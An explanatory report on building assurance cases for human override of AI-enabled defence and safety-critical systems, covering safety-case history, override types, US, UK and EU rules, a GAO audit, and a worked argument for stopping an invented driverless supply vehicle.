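# Assurance cases for human override of AI-enabled defence and safety-critical systems

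## Assurance cases, overrides and learned components: the basic ideas

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property when used in a stated way and place. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. The nuclear, rail, offshore oil, aviation and defence industries all use safety cases, often because a regulator requires one before a system can operate.

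A human override is any action by which a person vetoes, replaces or stops what a system is doing or is about to do. Pressing the emergency stop button on a factory press is an override, and so is switching off an autopilot. When asked what happens if the learned part of a system goes wrong, designers often answer that a person will be watching and can step in. Whether that is true depends on the people, radios and brakes involved and on the time available, so the claim needs an argument and evidence like any other.

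### Where safety cases came from

Until 1974, British employers mostly worked under piecemeal, industry-specific rules that prescribed a remedy for each known danger. Lawmakers wrote these rules after accidents. According to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, nobody had the resources to keep the rules up to date with new technology.

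The nuclear industry moved away from this approach early. In October 1957 the core of a reactor at Windscale, in northwest England, caught fire and released radioactive material. The *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* records that Sir William Penney's committee of inquiry sat for nine days and interviewed 37 people. The fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and an inspectorate to enforce it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. From 1965 a licensing regime required nuclear operators to write safety cases.

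Chemical plants came next. An explosion at Flixborough in 1974 destroyed a plant and killed 28 workers, and two years later a release of dioxin at Seveso, in Italy, led European governments to adopt a common directive on major hazards. Britain put the directive into force in 1984, but only on land. On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, which was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for every installation.

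*Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) explains what was new in this. Barrell ran the government's offshore safety division and had to put Cullen's recommendations into practice. Under the 1984 rules, a company on land only had to give the regulator certain information. An offshore company now had to demonstrate that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, had evaluated the risks, and had reduced them (or would reduce them) as far as was reasonably practicable. The "reasonably practicable" standard lets a company weigh a risk against the time, trouble and cost of removing it, but the company carries the burden of proof. The regulator then had to accept or refuse the case. Some in the industry objected to formal acceptance, but Barrell thought it would make no sense to demand a demonstration and then decline to judge it.

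Disasters only partly explain the origin of safety cases, although Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, and most other accounts trace them to Windscale, Flixborough and Piper Alpha. Four years before Flixborough, Lord Robens began the review that led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 and moved British law from fixed remedies to goals that a company may meet in its own way. The explicit argument in a safety case came from work on software, well before anyone had to certify a neural network. In the late 1970s, British nuclear engineers had to fit a computer-based shutdown system into a safety case and found no good way to do it, so they began to write down why their evidence supported their conclusion.

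### Claims, argument and evidence

The British Ministry of Defence asks for a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given environment. To meet that standard, a claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting them have to fit together.

*Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) starts with the question of whether a car is roadworthy. The evidence is a certificate from Britain's compulsory annual test, which the car passed in April 2026 with two notes from the inspector, one of them about a nail in a tyre. The certificate doesn't include the argument needed to conclude from it that the car is roadworthy. Somebody has to argue that the test covers the parts whose failure would hurt people, that a pass in April still means something in November, and that the nail is harmless or the owner has had it removed. Tim Kelly, a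 safety researcher at York whose work the Military Aviation Authority follows closely, wrote that an argument is unfounded without evidence, and that even a large amount of evidence is unexplained without an argument.

A claim has to be a statement that someone can judge true or false. "The loaded truck can brake at 4 m/s² on wet concrete" is a claim because an engineer can test it, whereas "braking performance" is only a topic. Large claims break down into smaller ones until each rests on evidence such as a test report, an analysis or a service record. All of this material together is the safety case. Managers usually receive a safety case report, which summarises the state of the case on a certain date.

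The manual also borrows a comparison with a court of law from Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who reviewed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. A barrister can't win just by presenting a lot of exhibits; she has to explain why they support her client. Haddon-Cave was explicit that the comparison doesn't extend to the presumption of innocence, because nobody presumes that a system is safe.

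The definition in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which Stroud reproduces, requires a "convincing and sound argument". An argument is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and every premise is true. But Hawkins observes that safety arguments are mostly inductive, which means that the evidence makes the claim likely without proving it. For example, a thousand successful emergency stops don't prove that the next one will work. Some doubt always remains, and a good case includes it. Reviewers call a stated reason for doubt a defeater, and much of their job is looking for defeaters.

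A case also has to state its limits. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network for safety-critical systems, advises authors to state their assumptions, justify their choice of top-level claim and method of reasoning, and record known deficiencies and the limits within which the case is valid. A case holds only for a particular context, so anyone who moves a system to a new site or gives it a new job has to check whether the old argument still applies.

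Long arguments are hard to follow in prose, so engineers usually draw them as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims, called goals, branch into smaller claims and end in references to evidence, with the context shown alongside. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out the rules. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) builds the argument from the three elements in its name. Adelard, the safety consultancy that developed it, presents it in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. GSN is more common, according to Hawkins, and both go back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1950s account of everyday argument. The choice between them hardly matters for override.

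### An invented supply vehicle

Suppose a driverless supply vehicle travels at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h) on a military base. The vehicle and its numbers are invented. The vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², losing 4 m/s of speed each second. A learned component marks people, other vehicles and obstacles in images from the vehicle's cameras.

A remote operator watches video from the vehicle and can send it a stop command by radio. Braking starts 0.7 s after the operator presses the button, because of delays in the radio link and the brakes. In the situation of most interest, a person in the vehicle's path becomes visible on the operator's screen when the vehicle is 40 m away.

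Suppose the learned component misses the person. The developer wants to claim that the vehicle is still acceptably safe because the operator can stop it. Whether 40 m is enough depends partly on a stopping calculation and partly on the operator, who has to notice the person before the numbers above apply.

### Approving, vetoing, taking over, halting

"A human can always intervene" may mean any of four things, and an assurance case that supports one of them may provide no support for the others.

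The operator might approve each action beforehand. For example, the vehicle waits at a junction until the operator presses "proceed". Strictly speaking, this isn't an override, because there is no action to override until the operator gives permission. If the operator falls asleep or the radio fails, the vehicle stays where it is.

A veto reverses the default. The operator's screen shows that the vehicle will cross the junction in ten seconds, and it crosses unless the operator refuses. If the operator is asleep, the vehicle crosses every junction. Both arrangements have a person, a screen and a decision for every junction, but the veto protects only if the operator is attentive and fast enough every time.

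Taking over control is more demanding. The operator steers and brakes from a distance, so the video has to be good enough to drive by and the controls have to respond without much delay. The operator also needs to understand what the vehicle was doing. This may take a while for someone who has watched a screen for three hours, and the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime.

Halting is the easiest override for the person, who only has to press a button, but it relies heavily on the halt mechanism, meaning the whole technical chain from the command to the brakes. If the radio link drops at the wrong moment, the command never arrives, and the vehicle keeps moving unless its designers have made it brake automatically whenever it loses the link. The invented vehicle has only a halt command, so its operator can't steer it around anyone.

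People in defence and AI policy often reduce all this to two phrases. A person is "in the loop" if the system must wait for their decision before it acts, as with approval beforehand. A person is "on the loop" if the system acts without waiting while they supervise and may step in, as with a veto, a takeover or a halt. Usage varies, and some writers use "in the loop" for any human involvement. Being in or on the loop does not mean that the person can intervene effectively. Someone who supervises twelve vehicles on twelve small screens is on the loop for all of them, but an assurance case needs evidence beyond the label that this person can notice a problem and act on it in time.

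Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, warns that safety must not depend on superhuman efforts from users. It describes expecting instant reactions in a confusing situation as "both unfair and unsafe". Many override claims come close to requiring such reactions.

### Why stopping may not be enough

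A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without unacceptable risk. Standing still is often a safe state for a vehicle, but this depends on where it stops. Dstl notes that a stationary car is fine in a parking space but may be dangerous in the middle lane of a motorway or on a level crossing. Even if the halt works, the supply vehicle could block the only road out of the fire station, or stop beside a burning fuel store while carrying ammunition. An aircraft in flight cannot usefully halt, and its nearest safe state may be on a runway twenty minutes away.

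A claim that the operator can stop the vehicle needs evidence about the operator, the radio and the brakes. A claim that the operator can bring the vehicle to a safe state also needs evidence about every place where it might stop, and about how long it can safely stay there before somebody recovers it.

Stopping too often is also a problem. Dstl points out that a system that spends most of its time in a stationary safe state isn't much use. An operator who halts the vehicle at every shadow will soon be under pressure to stop doing so.

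### Learned components

In ordinary software, a programmer writes an instruction for each case, and a reviewer can trace that instruction back to a requirement. A learned component's behaviour comes from training on data. For the supply vehicle, engineers collect many images, label the people and vehicles in them, and run a procedure that adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. Dstl calls the result an approximate mapping from inputs to outputs.

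The training images are the only specification of what a person looks like, and they are an imprecise one. If no image shows a mechanic kneeling beside a wheel, the engineers have no particular reason to expect the network to mark one correctly. Dstl also notes that when a learned algorithm fails a test, it can be hard to know what to change, whereas in ordinary software the programmer can usually find the faulty instruction.

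Discussions of such components often confuse determinism with predictability. A system is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. It is predictable if someone can know the output for an input that nobody has tried yet. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 18 °C is both. Its owner knows it will turn the heating on at 11.3 °C without having tested that temperature.

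A neural network can be deterministic without being predictable. Engineers normally freeze the weights once training ends, so the network gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. (Some processors add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits. Engineers can usually switch this off, but doing so slows the calculation.) However, a camera on a moving vehicle practically never delivers the same image twice. A grey picture only 100 pixels square, with 256 shades for each pixel, allows about 10^24,082 different inputs. Testers can try only a vanishingly small share of them, and they have no rule like the thermostat's for predicting the network's answers to the rest. Changes to an image too small for a human eye to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Good results on a set of test images therefore give confidence for those images, as Dstl puts it,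 but may give little insight into failures on the images the network receives in service.

The word "predictable" confuses even people who know all this. Dstl warns in one chapter that autonomous systems can behave unpredictably and remarks in another that they tend to be much more predictable than humans. Both can be true, because a machine may behave more consistently than a tired driver and still fail on a scene that no driver would find difficult.

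Predictability is the property that matters for an override claim, and the developer needs it only within the operating domain, the stated conditions under which the vehicle is meant to work. It needn't be exact. A brake that takes between 0.2 and 0.4 s to respond is not strictly repeatable, but an engineer can plan around it. Established certification practice developed around components for which determinism and predictability mostly went together, and some of its assumptions fail when a component has one without the other. If the supply vehicle hits someone, an investigator can replay the recorded images through the frozen network and get the same miss every time, but the operator watching the screen beforehand had no way to know that the network would fail on that scene.

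## What defence and safety rules require, and what audits find in practice

An engineer who has to argue that an operator can stop the supply vehicle will find little in the rules about how well the stop must work. American, British and European rules all call for some kind of human control, and some explicitly mention a stop function. But they mostly leave the developer to set numerical requirements, such as how fast the operator must react and how often the stop command may fail.

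### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to the supply vehicle, presumably even when the cargo is ammunition. It would apply if the army mounted a gun on the roof that picked its own targets. The developer of an unarmed vehicle could still borrow from the directive, because it discusses stopping a machine in some detail.

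An autonomous weapon, in the directive's terms, can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Adding an override doesn't take a weapon out of this category. The weapon becomes an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, whose operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. (A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.)

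The phrase about damage sets a time limit without giving a number. To meet it, a developer has to know how quickly the damage builds up and show that a person can notice, decide and act in time. The directive also defines failure broadly, so a developer has to consider more than broken parts. The definition includes human error, poor interaction between person and machine, degraded communications, jamming, and situations that nobody anticipated.

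The best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon could comply even if nobody watched it or approved each shot, provided that commanders exercised enough judgment when they chose the weapon, the place and the time.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete engagements within a timeframe, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. When an enemy jams the radio, the weapon can't get that input, so it has to end the engagement by itself.

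Trained operators must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions, an interface they can readily understand, and feedback on the system's status. An assurance case should treat these requirements separately from the automatic stop, which works only if the weapon detects that it has gone outside its limits. If a learned component mistakes a tractor for a tank inside the permitted area and at the permitted time, the weapon is still within its limits and the automatic stop will not trigger, so a person would have to notice the mistake.

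Testing continues after the weapon enters service. The department has to test changes made after the initial operational tests to make sure they haven't degraded critical safety features. Each new "operating state" needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require a new test of the whole system. Retraining a neural network could change which images lead to braking without changing the list of states (driving, braking and stopped, for example). The general requirement to test changes covers retraining, but the specific rules on new states and moves between them might not. Retraining may also be frequent, since the directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data.

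Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, unless it fits one of several exemptions. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and engage only materiel, such as incoming missiles. A human override therefore helps a weapon avoid senior review even though the operator would have very little time to use it in such attacks. The restriction to materiel probably justifies the exemption better than the override does. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need, but not the design requirements described above.

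The directive sets no minimum reliability for a deactivation command, so a developer can't tell from it whether one failed stop in a hundred is acceptable. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on thresholds of risk and reliability.

### Who may hold the stop

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. As of late November there is no confirmed public text of an update, so it is unclear whether the department missed the deadline or has an unreleased update. The 2023 wording is still the one to work from. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for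 a more modest update, on the grounds that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Under the memorandum, agencies must also ensure that no commercial entity or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) gives a broader version, in which no entity, "commercial or otherwise", can do these things without prior approval.

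The memorandum's grammar leaves unclear whether approval covers only modifications or shutdowns too, which matters to a supplier drafting a contract. If it covers only modifications, a company is barred from holding a shutdown capability at all. The fact sheet reads as though approval covers both.

None of this stops a soldier from halting a vehicle. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can watch what a system does and correct it when necessary. The difficulty arises when someone outside the government has the power to halt a system.

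Suppose the manufacturer of the supply vehicle discovers in its own laboratory that the latest network doesn't recognise people in hooded rain capes. A manufacturer of civilian vehicles might disable the function across its whole fleet that afternoon. The military supplier has to tell the government and wait for it to order or approve a halt. This restriction makes sense because no army wants a supplier, or someone who has hacked the supplier, to be able to switch off its trucks in a war. But it means that the people who know most about the fault can't stop the vehicles themselves. The assurance case therefore needs to provide a substitute, such as a duty officer who receives the warning at any hour and has the authority to stop the fleet.

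A supplier may also be able to disable the vehicle in less obvious ways, even if nobody intended this, because the vehicle's network runs on the supplier's servers or its software licence can expire. Agencies must also move to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year, so suppliers have a strong reason to remove any remote stop that might breach the policy.

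An enemy would also want to use a remote stop. Designers can protect the command with encryption and authentication, but a check that rejects a forged command can also reject or delay a real one. The assurance case therefore needs evidence both that outsiders can't stop the vehicle and that the operator still can.

The memorandum also called for standardised test methods for national security AI within 120 days. These might eventually supply some of the missing thresholds, but officials must first submit them for review and will publish them only "where appropriate".

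### From approving to monitoring

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, which is how the armed forces decide what to fire at. The document isn't secret, but the Pentagon hasn't published it. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy, and NDTV carries Bloomberg's account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans could then veto or halt an action but would no longer approve it beforehand, so it would go ahead if they did nothing. Another passage suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

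A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the revised doctrine because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine's chapter is about the future. But the doctrine also predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, which would leave a human monitor less time to intervene. It notes "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and says unambiguous ethical guidelines are needed, but doesn't provide them.

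### British policy

Britain's principal policy is JSP 936, *Dependable AI*. The Ministry of Defence published the first part in 2024. It covers AI across defence, so a British version of the supply vehicle would come under it. JSP 936 puts into practice the ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, one of which calls for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. The ministry's 2022 policy left those means fairly open. For weapons, either real-time supervision or setting the limits within which the weapon operates could count as human involvement.

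The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that each of the ministry's component organisations nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who has to make sure that the organisation has the processes and escalation methods to demonstrate that it has addressed each principle. Offshore safety cases also require a demonstration. However, the senior officer is responsible for processes, and an organisation could have a careful process for considering human control and still field a vehicle whose stop command arrives too late. The ministry describes these arrangements as the start of a journey.

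In an October 2025 notice, the Military Aviation Authority lists manual overrides and "kill" switches among possible mitigations for an assurance deficit, which is a gap between the confidence a claim needs and the confidence its evidence gives. The authority regulates aircraft, but developers of ground vehicles are also tempted to close such a gap by adding a switch.

Suppose tests show that the supply vehicle's network misses one person in 1,000, and the safety case requires that the vehicle fail to stop for no more than one in 100,000. The developer adds the remote operator as a mitigation. To meet the requirement, the operator has to catch 99 of every 100 people the network misses. If the developer has no evidence that operators can do this, the deficit remains but now concerns the operator. The developer also cannot rely on the operator's success rate in ordinary conditions, because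 the operator and the network both depend on the vehicle's cameras, and rain that hides a person from the network may also hide that person from the operator.

### The European stop button

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is more explicit about stopping a system. It applies to AI systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as safety components used in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

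The words "in a safe state" mean that a provider must show that the system is safe once stopped, as well as that the button cuts the power. Switching off traffic signals at a busy junction, for example, may be worse than leaving the system running. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Awareness alone is a weak protection, and a provider would still need evidence that people disagree with the machine when it is wrong.

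The act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The supply vehicle is therefore exempt while it is used only for army work. If a military system also has civil uses, those uses can bring it under the act.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety legislation. Until then, Article 14 is mainly useful as a statement of what European lawmakers think an override should do.

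### Judgment beforehand or control throughout

Governments disagree about when a human must control a weapon, and have debated the question for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In December 2025, a draft from the expert group working on rules, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those functions. The text under discussion in March 2026 proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's statement to delegates in a UN transcript.

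The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The talks have so far produced no new obligation to fit an override.

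In a statement recorded in another UN transcript, Turkey said that "control" should not mean constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It defended autonomous functions that operate within mission parameters a human has authorised. There are good practical reasons for this view. A commander planning an attack may have maps, intelligence reports, a legal adviser and several hours, while an operator during the attack may have a poor video feed and two seconds. Nobody can consider twenty incoming missiles one at a time. An enemy who can jam a radio link can also choose when a weapon that depends on it stops working. Armies have long used weapons they can't recall, such as artillery shells, while holding the people who fire them responsible.

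Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that human control over a military AI system requires a robust understanding of its operating boundaries. He says this understanding comes from development, testing and training.

Those who want humans to remain able to intervene can answer that an authorisation is only as reliable as the prediction it is based on. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. An artillery shell lands soon after the crew fires it, so the commander's information is still current. A weapon that searches an area for six hours may attack using information that is six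 hours old, and a column of refugees may have arrived in that time.

Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires a party to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. To comply, a party would probably need some way to watch the attack and stop it. The United States has not ratified the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit weapons that humans can't meaningfully control.

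Defenders of prior authorisation reply that the duty in Article 57 arises only when something becomes apparent, and that a stop button doesn't make anything apparent to an operator who can't see the target. This is a fair objection to a badly designed override, but a less convincing reason to have no override, because designers can often improve what the operator sees.

Much of the disagreement is about how far the situation can change between the authorisation and the attack, and how well anyone can predict the system's behaviour in that time. Prior authorisation seems justified for defence against missiles that arrive within seconds, where a late override would mostly give false comfort. The case for it is much weaker for a weapon that searches for hours, and weaker still if the weapon has learned components, because the commander who sets the limits can't foresee which scenes the network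 will get wrong within those limits.

The supply vehicle can use both kinds of control. A commander could authorise it to run only between midnight and four in the morning, on a fenced road closed to people on foot. These limits would probably protect more people than the remote stop. They need their own evidence, for instance that someone checks the fence for holes and that the vehicle won't start at five. The remote stop is still worth keeping in case a mechanic climbs over the fence, as long as the safety case doesn't depend on the operator seeing him every time.

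### What the Government Accountability Office found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's responsible AI work on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a National Public Radio story, says the GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten of the more than 300 projects that use AI. The projects included tools that identify targets and process surveillance. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the respondents as ten components of the department, each with one selected use case. Both articles are presumably describing the same ten sets of answers.

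Six of the ten officials told the GAO that their teams had identified risks with using the project in an operational environment. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets of responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

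The answer about risks is easy to misread, because a team that has identified a risk may simply have looked harder than a team that hasn't. Every safety case should list some risks. It would be more worrying if the other four teams had found none because they hadn't looked, but the figures don't show whether they looked.

The answers about monitoring bear more directly on override. For autonomous weapons that go through senior review, the 2023 directive requires a monitoring regime before fielding, to identify changes in the environment, the data or the use that might cause failures. If the project is such a weapon, its team has to settle the question before fielding. "Don't know" doesn't mean "no", though, and the team on an early project may not have considered the question yet.

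Ten projects are too few to estimate how common any of this is. If the GAO had drawn them at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 7% to 65% of all projects, at the usual 95% confidence level. But the GAO selected the use cases, so even that range may not hold. The survey can still show that certain situations exist. However the GAO picked the teams, at least three of them had an official who didn't know about future monitoring. The press accounts don't describe any question about whether an operator could stop the system in time, and settling that would require a test, not a survey of officials.

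The review also looked at the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help these teams. By February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, Military Times reports. Its working council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four components told the GAO that they had problems during that time that more collaboration could have eased. As of April 2026, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the plan that contains the six tenets.

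Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told National Public Radio that the tenets come from a memo and are not a department instruction. But the 2023 directive requires the AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the pathway, which gives the tenets more force for weapons. Weapons developers therefore have to comply with a plan that the department had left almost half unfinished, and the office that can help them has three people. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage. By 22 October it had done neither, and officials had told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the parent office was restructuring.

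## Building the argument: claims, evidence and defeaters for one override

The rules set no figure, so the developer of the supply vehicle has to decide how good the remote stop must be and then argue that it meets that standard. The top claim is that, throughout the operating domain, the operator can bring the vehicle to a safe state before it harms anyone. As worded, this claim is too vague to test.

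"Can" is the most problematic of these words. A half-asleep operator can stop the vehicle in the sense that the button still works. By the figures in the earlier example, "can" has to mean that the operator stops the vehicle for at least 99 of every 100 people the network misses. "Throughout the operating domain" needs a list of roads, speeds, weather and the number of vehicles per operator. Users of Claims-Arguments-Evidence call replacing a loose claim with a precise one "concretion", and it is easy to get wrong. If the precise claim covers only daylight, every claim below it may be true even though the vehicle hits people at night.

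Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's digital and AI office, start from a broader claim in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They want every system's case to show that the system will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle". The override claim would sit under this one, as part of the argument about risk. Because the case must also cover outcomes, the developer can't make the override look good simply by telling operators to stop whenever they feel unsure.

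### Seven links

Suppose the network fails to detect a mechanic crossing the road. Seven things have to happen before the vehicle has stopped safely, and the developer turns each into a claim.

| What has to happen | Evidence that would support it | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanic becomes visible on the operator's screen | Recordings of the screen while staff step out at surveyed spots, by day and by night | The picture has frozen and shows the road as it was two seconds ago |
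| The operator notices him | Unannounced trials late in ordinary shifts | The operator has watched the vehicle avoid people for weeks and no longer looks closely |
| The operator correctly decides to stop | Trials that mix real hazards with harmless scenes | The operator assumes that the vehicle has detected the mechanic and will brake |
| The operator issues the command | Logs of button presses, and tests of the console layout | The operator selects the wrong vehicle |
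| The command arrives | Radio measurements along every road, with other equipment transmitting | The link drops behind the fuel store, or an enemy jams it |
| The vehicle obeys | Brake tests with a full load, and analysis of the software between receiver and brakes | The driving software sends an order to accelerate at the same moment |
| The resulting state is safe | A survey of stopping places and recovery times | The truck behind runs into the stationary vehicle |

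All seven have to hold on the same occasion. If each held 99 times in 100 and the failures were unrelated, the chain would hold only about 93 times in 100. But the failures are probably related. Heavy rain can blur the picture, weaken the radio signal and lengthen the braking distance at the same time. A developer who measures the radio on a dry day and tests operators in an office with perfect video has some evidence for each link but very little for the chain in bad weather.

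The table also has a logical gap. All seven claims could be true and the mechanic could still die, because the delays add up and the vehicle might stop a metre too late. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way to build assurance cases that requires authors to close such gaps. Each step should be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true as well. Where the smaller claims fall short, the author adds a side claim. The supply vehicle's case needs one side claim that all the delays together fit within the time before the vehicle reaches the mechanic, and another that no eighth link is missing.

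Ordinary engineering can support the claim that the vehicle obeys better than it can support the other claims, as long as the developer keeps learned components out of the halt mechanism. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone can't justify very high confidence, and that engineers also need a thorough understanding of how the system works inside. Engineers can have that understanding of a receiver, a relay and a brake valve, but nobody understands a neural network or an operator as thoroughly.

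### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Suppose the developer supports the claim that operators notice people with certificates from a two-day training course. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the two:

(P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|not c))

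Here P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true. The result is near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. If 95% of attentive operators and 90% of inattentive ones hold the certificate, the result is about 0.03, so the certificate is very weak evidence that an operator is attentive.

Suppose someone puts ten dummies in the vehicle's path over several ordinary shifts, without warning, and the operator stops for all ten. An operator who stops for 99% of people would do this about 90% of the time, and one who stops for 85% would do so about 20% of the time. The measure is about 0.64. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating such numbers in a real case, where the probabilities would be guesses. Rough answers such as "high" and "low" are enough to show that the certificate is weak evidence.

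An assurance case must also justify the step from a measurement to what it means. For example, a developer may have measured that the brakes came on within 0.7 s of the button press in 60 tests, but needs to claim that the vehicle obeys a stop command anywhere in the operating domain. A reviewer should examine this step closely, because all 60 tests may have used a new vehicle with fresh brakes.

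### Rebutting and undercutting

A rebutting defeater gives reason to think that a claim is false. For example, the operator failed to stop the vehicle for three of twenty dummies. An undercutting defeater gives reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. For example, the operator stopped the vehicle for all twenty dummies but knew they were coming. The developer would probably have to respond to the three missed dummies by changing the vehicle, the operator's job or the claim, but may only need to repeat the badly run trial.

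The terms for defeaters vary between authors. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three kinds and reserves "undercutting" for flaws in the reasoning. A faulty stopwatch would be an "undermining" defeater in that scheme, because it makes the evidence unreliable. Bloomfield and Rushby would call both kinds of flaw undercutting.

A reviewer can object before she knows exactly what is wrong. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) allows her to attach a doubt as vague as "I think there's something missing here" to any part of the case. The affected claim and every claim that rests on it, up to the top-level claim, then count as unsupported, which forces someone to investigate. The investigator either dismisses the doubt or refines it into a specific defeater with its own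 argument and evidence.

A developer can deal with a defeater in three ways. The first is to refute it by showing that it is false. If it is true, the developer can change the system or the claim so that it no longer applies. The third is to accept it as a residual doubt, stating it openly and explaining why its likelihood and consequences are tolerable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until every defeater has been addressed in one of these ways, and recommends deciding which to tackle first, since safety teams rarely have time for all of them at once. Goal Structuring Notation also lets reviewers mark challenges on the diagram, but it leaves experts to judge how those challenges affect the rest of the argument.

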